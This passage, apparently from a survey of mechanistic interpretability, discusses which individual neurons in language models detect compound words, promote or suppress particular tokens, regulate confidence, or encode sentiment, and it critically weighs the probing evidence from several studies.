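A score that is poor at k = 1 and excellent at k = 3 is also ambiguous. The feature may be in superposition, with each of the three neurons responding to many other things, or it may be a composite of simpler features that each have their own neuron. In Pythia 6.9B, the researchers found single neurons that track a person's gender and others that track whether the person is alive. If a model also had a neuron for soccer players, it would not need a separate one for living female soccer players, because a probe could detect that feature by combining the three.

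### Twenty-one compound words

The conclusions we can draw from probing for a phrase depend on the negative examples. If the positives are occurrences of "social security" and the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that fires on every "security" will look like an almost perfect detector of the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used hard negatives, which contain one of the two words without the other.

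They started from the thousand most common pairs of alphabetic tokens in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They removed pairs in which either word predicts the other more than 30% of the time, because one word alone would then be strong evidence for the phrase. From the rest, they hand-picked 21 whose meaning differs clearly from that of the separate words, including "social security", "prime factors", "blood pressure", "living room" and "side effects".

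The dataset for each pair has 2,000 passages of 24 tokens that end with the phrase, 4,000 that end with its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that end with its second word preceded by something else. The probe reads only the last token. A neuron that fires on every "security" therefore has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.33 (2,000/6,000), and an F1 score of 0.5.

Even so, the researchers found many individual neurons for each compound word that separated the phrase from the negatives almost perfectly. This test alone would have suggested dozens of bigram detectors, but when the researchers recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. The hard negatives had ruled out neurons that respond to "social" or "security" alone, but they didn't include unrelated text such as "prime factors" or German.

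For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 (counting from 0) of the 70-million-parameter model fires at "factors" in "prime factors", at "Coven" in "International Coven", and in many other phrases. Its strongest activations show little of this variety. On 10 billion tokens of the Pile, 16 of its top 20 examples are the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A reader could mistake it for a detector of one German word fragment from those 20 examples alone, or of "prime factors" from the probe results alone.

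Neurons like this one are polysemantic, but a long list of triggers is not always a sign of superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, point out that a neuron active at both "river bank" and "savings bank" may just be responding to the word "bank". They compared activations for 407 ambiguous words in nine models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. In every model, the same word used in two senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two synonyms did. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

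After correcting for shared word forms, Ait Hou and Hwa reclassified about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that score as polysemantic on standard measures, and they regard this figure as a lower bound. Shared word forms cannot explain neuron 111, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common.

### Isolating a phrase by adding neurons

A later layer can combine several neurons to identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues examined three neurons in the same layer that all fire on "social security" and mostly do not fire when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other token combination in the researchers' sample.

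For example, suppose that each of the three neurons has an activation of 2 on "social security", for a total of 6. "Prime factors" activates only the first neuron, at 4, and a German word activates only the second, at 5. The first neuron alone can't single out "social security", because it responds more strongly to "prime factors". But the totals for "prime factors" and the German word are only 4 and 5, so a cut-off of 5.5 on the sum picks out the right phrase. The method works as long as the neurons' other triggers differ.

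A network could use such a sum without an additional mechanism. If the three neurons' output vectors share a component, the residual stream receives that component three times on "social security" and once on "prime factors". A neuron in a later layer with a suitable offset can then respond to "social security" but not to "prime factors".

Another hypothetical calculation indicates how many phrases this scheme could distinguish. If each neuron in a layer fired on a random 1% of all phrases, independently of the others, an unrelated phrase would activate all three neurons in a given triple with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains 4,096 × 4,095 × 4,094 / 6 triples, or about 11.4 billion. If the model had to distinguish a million phrases, the triple for "social security" would give about one false alarm among them, and adding a fourth neuron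 would reduce the expected number to 0.01.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that neurons fire independently, which real neurons are unlikely to satisfy. All neurons in a layer receive the same vector. Those that fire on "social security" respond to some mixture of "security" and a trace of "social", so they may well fire together on "social insurance" or "national security". Suppose that whenever the first neuron fires on a phrase, the second and third each have a 50% chance of firing too. The probability of a false alarm then rises to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. The layer also can't represent 11.4 billion phrases just because it has 11.4 billion triples, since many triples share two of their three neurons and are hard to tell apart. The argument still supports the weaker claim that a layer can distinguish far more phrases than it has neurons, particularly since only one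 two-word phrase can end at any given token, an advantage that context features lack.

Three may not be the right number. In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, one to five neurons usually stood out for each compound word, but the rest of the top 50 were also fairly good at identifying it. Probes improved as k increased, then abruptly stopped improving. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the value of k where this happened may indicate how many neurons the model uses.

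To check that these results depend on the neurons and not just on the information in the layer, they also multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which mixes all the neurons into new combinations, and ran the same probes on these combinations. The best 50 neurons predicted the compound words better than the best 50 random combinations. If the model had stored phrases in directions unrelated to the neuron axes, the two sets should have done about equally well.

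### A signature in the weights

Tests of 21 phrases are weak evidence about the thousands of others a model may recognise. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of superposition that would be visible in every neuron's weights, and derived one from a small construction.

Imagine n features, only one of which is present at a time, squeezed into a plane. Each feature gets a vector of length α, and the vectors point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. One ReLU neuron per feature then has to recover which feature was present, using that feature's vector as its input weights. When feature i is present, the dot product at neuron j is

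α² cos(2π(i − j)/n)

The correct neuron receives α², and its neighbours on the circle receive nearly as much, α² cos(2π/n). The offset must be b = −α² cos(2π/n) to silence the neighbours. The correct neuron must then output 1, so α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1. Solving for α and b gives the following values.

| Features in the plane | Length of input weights, α | Offset, b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
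| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 |
| 20 | 4.52 | −19.43 |

As features become more crowded, the angles between them shrink. Large input weights magnify the small differences that remain, and a large negative bias removes what neighbouring features have in common. Neurons involved in this kind of superposition should therefore have large input weights and strongly negative biases.

The researchers multiplied the length of each neuron's input vector by its offset in the seven Pythia models. The early layers differed strikingly from the rest in the predicted direction, so the researchers suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than later ones. This agrees with their finding of compound-word neurons in the early layers.

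However, the signature is an unreliable test of individual neurons. The construction has one neuron per feature, so it describes crowding in the residual stream that the neurons read from, not neurons that share features among themselves. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that something other than superposition could produce the same weights. One candidate is selectivity for a single feature. Their 2024 study of GPT-2 found that neurons which recur across training runs also tend to have large weights and strongly negative offsets compared with others in their layer, and these neurons looked unusually selective for single features. A neuron that stays inactive on nearly all text and fires sharply on one rare pattern needs a negative offset whether or not it shares that pattern with other neurons.

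### Trigram detectors in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis also counted phrase neurons. They kept the steps and 95% thresholds of the rule for word detectors, but let 1 to 50 trigrams (sequences of three tokens) account for a neuron's firings instead of one to five tokens.

Larger OPT models have more of these detectors, and the detectors in each layer mostly respond to trigrams that lower layers do not cover. The number of trigrams with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues interpret the jump as a qualitative difference, in that large models can represent more kinds of features.

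However, the rule does not require the first two tokens to matter. Suppose a fragment of an unusual surname occurs 40 times in the 5 million tokens, each time after different words. A neuron that fires on this fragment regardless of context fires on 40 different trigrams. It fires on every occurrence of each, and they account for all its firings. It therefore meets the rule for a trigram detector although it is a word detector, and it would appear on both lists. A detector of "weather" would not meet the rule, because a common word occurs in far more than 50 contexts, but a sample of this size contains many rare tokens.

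The jump at 30 billion parameters offers some evidence that the trigram detectors are more than rare-word detectors. It appears for trigrams but not for single tokens, and one might expect the two counts to rise together if the trigram detectors were only detecting rare words. But a new detector for one rare token adds one entry to the list of covered tokens and may add 40 to the list of covered trigrams, so a modest increase in rare-word detectors could cause a large jump in the trigram count.

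Hard negatives, in which the last token follows the wrong words, would separate the two cases. A phrase detector would not fire on them, so the researchers could remove a neuron from the trigram list if it fires on the surname fragment after any words. Many of the remaining neurons might still respond to single words, since three tokens often spell one long word. Those neurons would be joining pieces of a word, like a neuron that joins "Har" and "vard".

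### Neurons that respond to the previous token

In the 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues came across a GPT-2 neuron that fires on a token if the previous token contains a comma, and almost never otherwise. They then repeated their automatic tests for word detectors, but gave each token the label of the token before it. They found many more such neurons in GPT-2 medium, mostly in layers 4 to 6, deeper than the unigram neurons.

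A previous-token neuron detects only the first word of a bigram. One that fires after "social" is active at "security", "media" and "worker". Combined with other neurons, it can still identify a phrase. Suppose one neuron in a layer has an activation of 1 after "social" and another has an activation of 1 at "security". Their sum is 2 on "social security" but only 1 on "social media" or "national security". A probe that uses both neurons (k = 2) would identify the phrase perfectly, although neither neuron responds only to that phrase.

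This is the same problem as in the living female soccer player example, but with phrases, and it limits what probes with several neurons can show. It does not explain the compound-word neurons in Pythia, because each of them separated its phrase from both kinds of hard negative on its own.

Previous-token neurons also duplicate information that attention already supplies. The 2024 study cites them as an example of redundant paths through a network, which complicate ablation experiments. Silencing one of these neurons may have little effect if later layers can still get the previous token another way.

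### A test on 1,500 bigrams

The compound-word study covered 21 phrases in models from 2023. In 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated it on a larger scale with current models and compared neurons with transcoder units. They had noticed that neurons matched or beat transcoder units on most sparse-probing tasks, and that the exceptions were consistently the bigrams from the Pythia study.

They extracted 30.9 million different word pairs from a billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Of these, 11,614 occurred at least 3,000 times and offered enough hard negatives. The researchers ranked the remaining pairs by pointwise mutual information,

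log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance, and kept the top 1,500. This ranking favours words that belong closely together, whereas the Pythia study had excluded pairs in which one word strongly predicts the other. For each bigram, the researchers collected 1,600 occurrences, 800 passages in which the second word follows a different word, and 800 in which a different word follows the first.

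They ran probes on the first six layers and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They treated the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron as separate units. They then took the best single unit for each bigram from any of the six layers, found the place in a large sample of text where that unit was most active, and checked whether the bigram was there. (One passage of the paper describes this check as using the top ten examples, but the published rates are for the top one.)

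The table gives the mean AUC over all 1,500 bigrams in the best of the six layers, and the share of bigrams for which the chosen unit's top example contained the phrase.

| Units | AUC, k = 1 | AUC, k = 8 | Top example contains the bigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.891 | 0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.988 | 0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.960 | 0.995 | 0.6% |
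| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.992 | 0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, non-routed neurons | 0.873 | 0.987 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B, routed neurons | 0.957 | 0.997 | 20.1% |

The neurons of Gemma 3 4B seem only slightly worse than the transcoder units by AUC, and the difference almost disappears with eight units per probe. However, the best transcoder unit for a bigram was most active on that bigram in about 1,130 of 1,500 cases, while the best neuron never was.

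The two measures diverge because a probe is evaluated only on the passages in its dataset. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 on "social security", 1 on the hard negatives and 12 on a fragment of HTML. Its activation is higher on every positive than on any negative, so its AUC is 1, but its top example is the HTML. The Pythia researchers had the same problem when they moved from hard negatives to wider text.

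With k = 8, a probe can also do well by combining neurons that each respond to a single word. A neuron that fires on "security" after any word is more active on the positive examples than on the 800 negatives that end in something else, and equally active on the 800 that end in "security", which gives an AUC of 0.75. Adding a neuron that fires after "social" raises the AUC to 1. A result of 0.99 at k = 8 therefore does not require any neuron to respond specifically to the pair.

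Checking a unit's top example shows whether a bigram is its strongest trigger, but not what else activates it, so 75.6% is not a measure of precision. A neuron that fails this test may still help represent a bigram. The three Pythia neurons whose sum isolates "social security" would probably all fail, since other phrases can activate each of them more strongly. The rate of 0.0% is strong evidence that Gemma 3 4B has hardly any neurons dedicated to these bigrams, but the model could still represent them in superposition.

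A transcoder's success rate depends heavily on how researchers train it. The Qwen transcoder in the table is a "Matryoshka" transcoder, trained to make various initial portions of its list of units reproduce the MLP's output without the rest. An ordinary transcoder for the same model, with a similar AUC, had the bigram in the top example only 2.6% of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference to the training method more than to the quality of the units.

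Gemma 4 26B is the only model in which ordinary neurons often passed. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, with 704 neurons each. The model selects eight experts per layer for each token and also uses a shared MLP that is always active. Each layer therefore has 90,112 routed neurons, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B has neurons, so more phrases could have a dedicated neuron. Expert selection may also contribute, because a routed neuron can fire only on tokens that the model sends to its expert, which could exclude some of the neuron's unrelated triggers. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the result as preliminary.

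The researchers are also unsure whether the model itself uses the bigram features that transcoders find easily. A unit for a frequent phrase may help a transcoder reproduce the MLP's output even if nothing in the MLP corresponds to that unit. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that transcoder units matching no single neuron account for little of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's local behaviour, and that most of these units do not reappear when the researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start.

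These findings are only indirect evidence about the bigram units, because the retraining experiments used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, while the bigram units came from the first six layers, where few transcoder units resemble neurons. The experiments on split words give good evidence that the model somehow joins tokens in its early layers. It is not yet known whether the model has a separate direction for "social security", as the transcoder does.

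## Neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular words

Most word detectors in OPT lower the score of the word that triggers them. Researchers can see this by multiplying the detectors' output vectors by the unembedding matrix, the model's final matrix. They can also use this calculation to sort neurons by the words they promote before knowing what makes them fire.

### From output vector to token scores

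The unembedding matrix has one row, u_t, for each token t. Ignoring a final rescaling step, the score of token t is the dot product of u_t with the residual stream. The stream is a sum that includes a_j × w_out,j, so neuron j contributes

a_j × (u_t · w_out,j)

to the score. The dot products for all tokens form a list of 50,257 numbers in GPT-2, and computing them takes only the weights, not any text. Since the model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, only differences between scores matter. Adding 2 to every score changes nothing, while adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by e², or about 7.4.

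The list covers only the neuron's direct effect. A neuron in layer 5 also feeds into the attention heads and MLPs of every later layer, which may amplify its output, cancel it or use it to promote quite different words. Omitting these indirect effects matters less for neurons near the end of the network, and those in the last layer have no later neurons to affect.

Before computing the scores, GPT-2 normalizes the final vector by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries, so a neuron that makes the vector longer shrinks every score. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that appears to work this way. Its weights are among the largest in the model, even though training penalizes large weights. Yet its direct effect on the scores varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron. Raising its activation made the model's predictions less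 certain while mostly preserving the order of the candidate tokens. The researchers named it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the candidates.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), worked out the mechanism in GPT-2 Small. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding matrix almost ignores about a dozen directions in it. Six entropy neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to these directions. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated the test while keeping the normalization's divisor at its original value. For ordinary neurons, the two results were about the same. For the entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared in the second test, so that part must have come from the divisor.

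Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which gives the first odds of 7.4 to 1 over the second. Doubling the divisor reduces the scores to 2 and 1 and the odds to 2.7 to 1, but the first token is still more likely. When GPT-2 Small reads a passage for the second time, limiting one entropy neuron to its earlier average activation cuts the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B.

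An entropy neuron still has a list of most-promoted tokens, because some token always ranks highest. Readers can't tell whether such a list matters unless it also shows how strongly the neuron promotes each token.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues describe three types of neuron with a strong direct effect on token scores. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a related set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a related set. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, raising the scores of one part and lowering those of the other.

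The shape of the list is enough to tell them apart. If z_t is the neuron's effect on token t, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these effects over the vocabulary, then

skew = mean of ((z_t − μ)/s)³

kurtosis = mean of ((z_t − μ)/s)⁴

Skew is positive when the extreme values lie mostly above the mean and negative when they lie mostly below. Kurtosis is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest; a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The table gives both for three idealised neurons and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

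| Effect on token scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 350 tokens by 1 | 0.007 | 11.8 | 141 |
| Lowers 350 tokens by 1 | 0.007 | −11.8 | 141 |
| Raises half the tokens by 1, lowers the rest by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

High kurtosis therefore picks out prediction and suppression neurons, skew distinguishes the two, and high variance picks out partition neurons. In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which mostly appear in text as years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't, so it favours starting a new word over continuing the current one.

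These labels are correct only if the neuron's activation is positive when it has a substantial effect, which is a safe assumption for GPT-2 but not for gated models. A gated neuron with positive skew could suppress its words in some contexts and promote them in others, and finding out how often it does each would require recording its activations.

GPT-2 medium has several neurons that affect the scores of year tokens: prediction neurons raise them and suppression neurons lower them. Surprisingly, the suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the two kinds of neuron together produce a better-calibrated estimate than either could alone. For example, if two prediction neurons each add 3 to the scores of years and a suppression neuron subtracts 1,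 the scores still rise by 5. This account fits the weights and the recorded activations, but showing that the model's calibration depends on these neurons would require ablations.

A neuron's firing can thus be good evidence for a word that the neuron itself makes less likely. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found a clear case in GPT-2 XL. They trained probes on the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model. Probes using groups of neurons did better, and those using groups of prediction neurons sometimes beat the model. The comparison favors the probes, since they only had to distinguish "-ing" from other tokens on a balanced dataset, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary.

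### From promoting words to suppressing them

In GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become common after about the middle layer, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five training runs they examined. GPT-2's shared input and output embeddings alone might have produced it, so the researchers also checked five Pythia models, which keep the two separate, and found largely the same results.

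Lad and colleagues applied the same classification to models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. On average, prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the network. The proportions varied widely between families. In Microsoft's Phi models, prediction neurons reached nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons reached 25%, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

To see whether the predictions change at the same depths, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer, a technique called the logit lens. These intermediate predictions hardly approached the final one in the first half of the network, but began to do so rapidly where prediction neurons appeared.

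The role of the suppression neurons is less clear. They can make a prediction more confident by lowering the scores of other likely words, or less confident by lowering the score of the most likely word. In some Pythia models, the intermediate predictions become less certain in the last layers, which suggests that the second effect can be stronger.

### The " an" neuron

English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so a model that produces one token at a time needs some information about the word that will follow the article to choose between "a" and "an". In 2023, two researchers looked for where GPT-2 Large makes this choice. They wrote a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree that ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", it predicted " a".

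The researchers then ran the lemon prompt repeatedly, each time replacing one layer's activations with those from the apple prompt. This technique, activation patching, shows how much of the original gap between the scores of " an" and " a" each layer can restore. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 (of 36, counting from 0) stood out. When the researchers patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time, neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the gap. Patching the whole MLP restored 49%, so the effects of the other 5,119 neurons roughly cancelled out on this prompt.

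The neuron does this through its output vector, which has a much larger dot product with the embedding of " an" than with those of ordinary words such as " any" and " had". The few other tokens with high values include "An" and "an" without the space. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to score possible next tokens, so the neuron in effect raises the score of " an" by adding that word to the residual stream.

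To check whether the result held beyond one prompt, the researchers also recorded the neuron's activation on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was " an", and at the highest activations it always was. But the relationship was noisy. Other neurons in the model also promote " an", though less strongly, and may be responsible for predicting it in other contexts.

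The same search found a less clear example, neuron 1,921 of layer 28, which at first looked like a neuron for " though". Its activation did not reliably indicate that the model would predict " though", because the neuron also promotes " however". Picking the best-matching token for each neuron can therefore make a neuron for several words look like a neuron for one.

### Common words and rare words

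Some neurons change scores across the whole vocabulary according to how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them in the last layer of Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. They took the logarithm of every token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives a direction in the space of token scores. They then fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss. They measured it again after restoring only the part of the scores along the frequency direction. If this removes much of the change, the neuron must act largely by favouring common or rare tokens as a class. They highlight five such neurons, which they call token-frequency neurons, and report others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

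For example, suppose that one token makes up 1% of the text and another 0.001%. Their natural log frequencies differ by 6.9. A neuron that subtracts 0.1 times the log frequency from each token's score lowers the common token's score by 0.69 relative to the rare one's, which halves the ratio of their probabilities.

Neuron 417 in Pythia promotes rare tokens, yet it makes the model less confident and moves its predictions towards the overall token frequencies. This is surprising because Pythia's predictions are closer to those frequencies when the model is less certain, so a neuron that reduces confidence would be expected to promote common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

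Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, started from rare tokens instead. They fixed each neuron in Pythia 410M's last MLP at its average and measured the absolute change in loss on 25,088 tokens of web text. They counted a token as rare if it was in the less frequent half of the vocabulary and was a correctly spelled English word. When they ranked the neurons by effect, most of the influential ones followed a power law, in which influence falls steadily with rank. The top 1.7%, about 70 neurons, had more influence than that law predicts. They call these rare-token neurons. Some raise the probability of rare tokens and others lower it.

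A follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), covers larger models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. It counts tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare, but excludes the very rarest. About 1% of neurons again stood above the power law. No such group appeared for common tokens, which the researchers take as evidence that the neurons specialise in rare words.

But token-frequency neurons would produce the same contrast. The loss on a token depends on its score relative to the other likely candidates, most of which are common. A neuron that lowers the scores of all common tokens hardly changes the loss when the next token is common, but changes it considerably when the next token is rare. Some rare-token neurons may therefore be token-frequency neurons. Comparing the two lists for Pythia 410M, which both groups of researchers studied, would show how much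 they overlap.

The follow-up also examines whether rare-token neurons form clusters that fire together. Liu and colleagues conclude that they do not, as does Liu (2025) in *No Clustering, No Routing*. The evidence for this is weak, because the measure of clustering was higher for rare-token neurons than for random ones in all five models tested, though the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia 2.8B (0.34 against 0.18).

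### A map of GPT-2 Small's last MLP

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried to describe the whole last MLP of GPT-2 Small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh assigns roles to 27 of its 3,072 neurons and regards the rest as too entangled to interpret one by one. Balogh uses neuron 2,123 as a marker and divides 20 neurons, including the marker, into three groups by how often they fire on the 11.3% of tokens where the marker's activation exceeds 1. The table gives each group's role and the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, when Balogh set the group's neurons to zero.

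| Group | Neurons | Role according to Balogh | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Pushes towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Lower wrong candidates and repair word fragments | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| All three | 20 | | +2.1% |

The Core accounts for 54% of the size of the 20 neurons' combined output, yet removing it has little effect on average. Balogh's explanation is that the residual stream already supplies the Core's general push towards function words. Another explanation is that many of these neurons are entropy neurons. Three of the Core's five neurons (1,611, 2,123 and 2,910) and two of the Differentiators (584 and 2,378) are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues describe. Their output vectors are large but lie almost entirely in directions that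 the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. Their direct effect on even their top-ranked words, "the" and "in", is therefore very small, and much of their overall effect comes through the normalization.

The other seven named neurons each fire on 79% to 91% of tokens. The more of them fire at once, the less the MLP seems to help. When none fires, the MLP raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average. When four fire, the gain is 0.014, and when all seven fire, the MLP lowers the probability by 0.020. Balogh concludes that the MLP makes predictions worse when at least five fire.

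However, average probability is a doubtful measure of harm, because training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in one place and 0.001 in another, and a layer changes these to 0.85 and 0.01. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.43, but the average loss also falls, from 3.5 to 2.4. Neuron 2,378 has a similar effect. Stolfo and colleagues found that it slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and prevents much larger losses on wrong ones.

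Balogh also tested a method that earlier researchers had used to find "knowledge neurons", which supposedly store particular facts. On 20 factual prompts, the method selected many of the same neurons in this layer for nearly every fact. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. If these neurons stored separate facts, the selection should have differed from prompt to prompt, and removing them should have made the correct answer less likely. The test covered only one layer of one small model, so earlier layers may still contain such neurons.

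### Abstract conditions and plain words

A neuron with a simple output can have a complicated input. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) investigated what activates neurons like the one for " an". In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they selected the 40 neurons whose output vectors best matched the embedding of a single token. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They then multiplied the output of every earlier attention head by the neuron's input vector to see which heads had activated it.

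Different attention heads can activate the same neuron in different contexts. For example, one neuron promotes the word "number", and one head activates it in phrases about rank, such as "debuted at number one", while another activates it in phrases about identification, such as "passport number". A neuron for "as" receives input from a head that responds to comparisons like "as early as", but not to "such as" or "so long as".

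These examples are the clearest cases. To test the explanations, the researchers had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to classify new prompts. The average score was 0.575, and guessing would score about 0.5, so most of the descriptions had little predictive value. The examples still show that a neuron can promote one word without being activated by any one word.

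A catalogue therefore needs separate labels for a neuron's input and output, because "word neuron" may describe only one of them. The "number" neuron might look polysemantic from its most activating text, since music charts and passports have little in common, but its output vector shows that they have the same next word. The OPT neuron for "weather" instead has one word as its input and several as its output.

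## Neurons for sentiment, language and code structure

A concept neuron responds to a property that many wordings share, so no short list of tokens or phrases describes what activates it. The best-known example is a unit in a recurrent network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict product reviews one byte at a time. The unit's value showed whether the text was favourable or unfavourable.

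### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, used a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. In an LSTM, each unit has a memory value c, which changes at every step:

c_new = f × c_old + i × g

Here g is a proposed new value between −1 and 1, and f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1. The unit keeps its old value when f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, and loses it when f is close to 0. The gates depend on the current input and on every unit's previous output, but the multiplications happen separately in each unit. Like σ in an MLP, this elementwise step makes the individual units special, and Radford and colleagues suggest that it may encourage a network to represent a concept in one unit.

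The model trained for about a month on 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, or 38 billion bytes, without labels marking them as positive or negative. To find out what it had learned, the researchers ran it on labelled reviews, recorded its 4,096 memory values after the last byte of each, and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from those values. They used an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's own account, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to the sentiment neuron.

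On IMDB film reviews, the neuron's final values formed two clusters, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this value alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the neuron holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains.

The representation was less useful on text that differed more from its training data. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, using 10,000 times as many labelled examples improved the full classifier by little more than one percentage point. The researchers suggest that details like hospitality and atmosphere matter in these reviews but rarely appear in product reviews. They also suspect that a byte-level model relies mainly on the last few sentences of a long text.

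The researchers then had the model write reviews while holding the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 throughout. At 1, the model praised trousers and a hammock, and at −1 it complained about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative samples also contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The neuron clearly influences what the model writes, but the published samples do not show how often the tone matched the neuron's setting or what the model would lose without the neuron.

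### Sentiment in the other 4,095 units

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how well sentiment could be predicted without the sentiment neuron. They trained classifiers on all of the original model's units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on that neuron alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on three sets of short reviews and on the longer IMDB reviews.

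| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Some other units, used alone, did about as well as the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, about 2.4% of the layer, and trained a classifier on each set. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford reviews.

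The two papers' numbers are compatible. Adding the other 4,095 units to the sentiment neuron gains only 0.58 points, which shows that they contain little information about sentiment beyond what the neuron already provides. They could still contain much of the same information, just as a second thermometer in a room gives the temperature but adds almost nothing to the first.

This reanalysis tests only whether a classifier can read sentiment from the neurons' values. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input, not from the language model. In an LSTM, each unit's output feeds into the gates of all the others at the next step, so the other 4,095 values depended partly on the sentiment neuron. One could test whether they carry sentiment independently by holding the neuron at zero while the model reads each review, then training a classifier on the rest.

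Another of their experiments gives evidence about which concept the model's final state represents. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, the accuracy of the classifier using all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17% on the Stanford reviews, about what one would expect if it labeled nearly every review positive. One added word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. The added words made little difference when the classifier used each unit's average over the whole review instead of its final value.

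The final state therefore depends heavily on the last few words. This agrees with the plots Radford and colleagues made of the sentiment neuron through individual reviews, where its value rose and fell with the tone of each passage. The neuron is better described as detecting whether the recent text is favourable than whether the whole review is.

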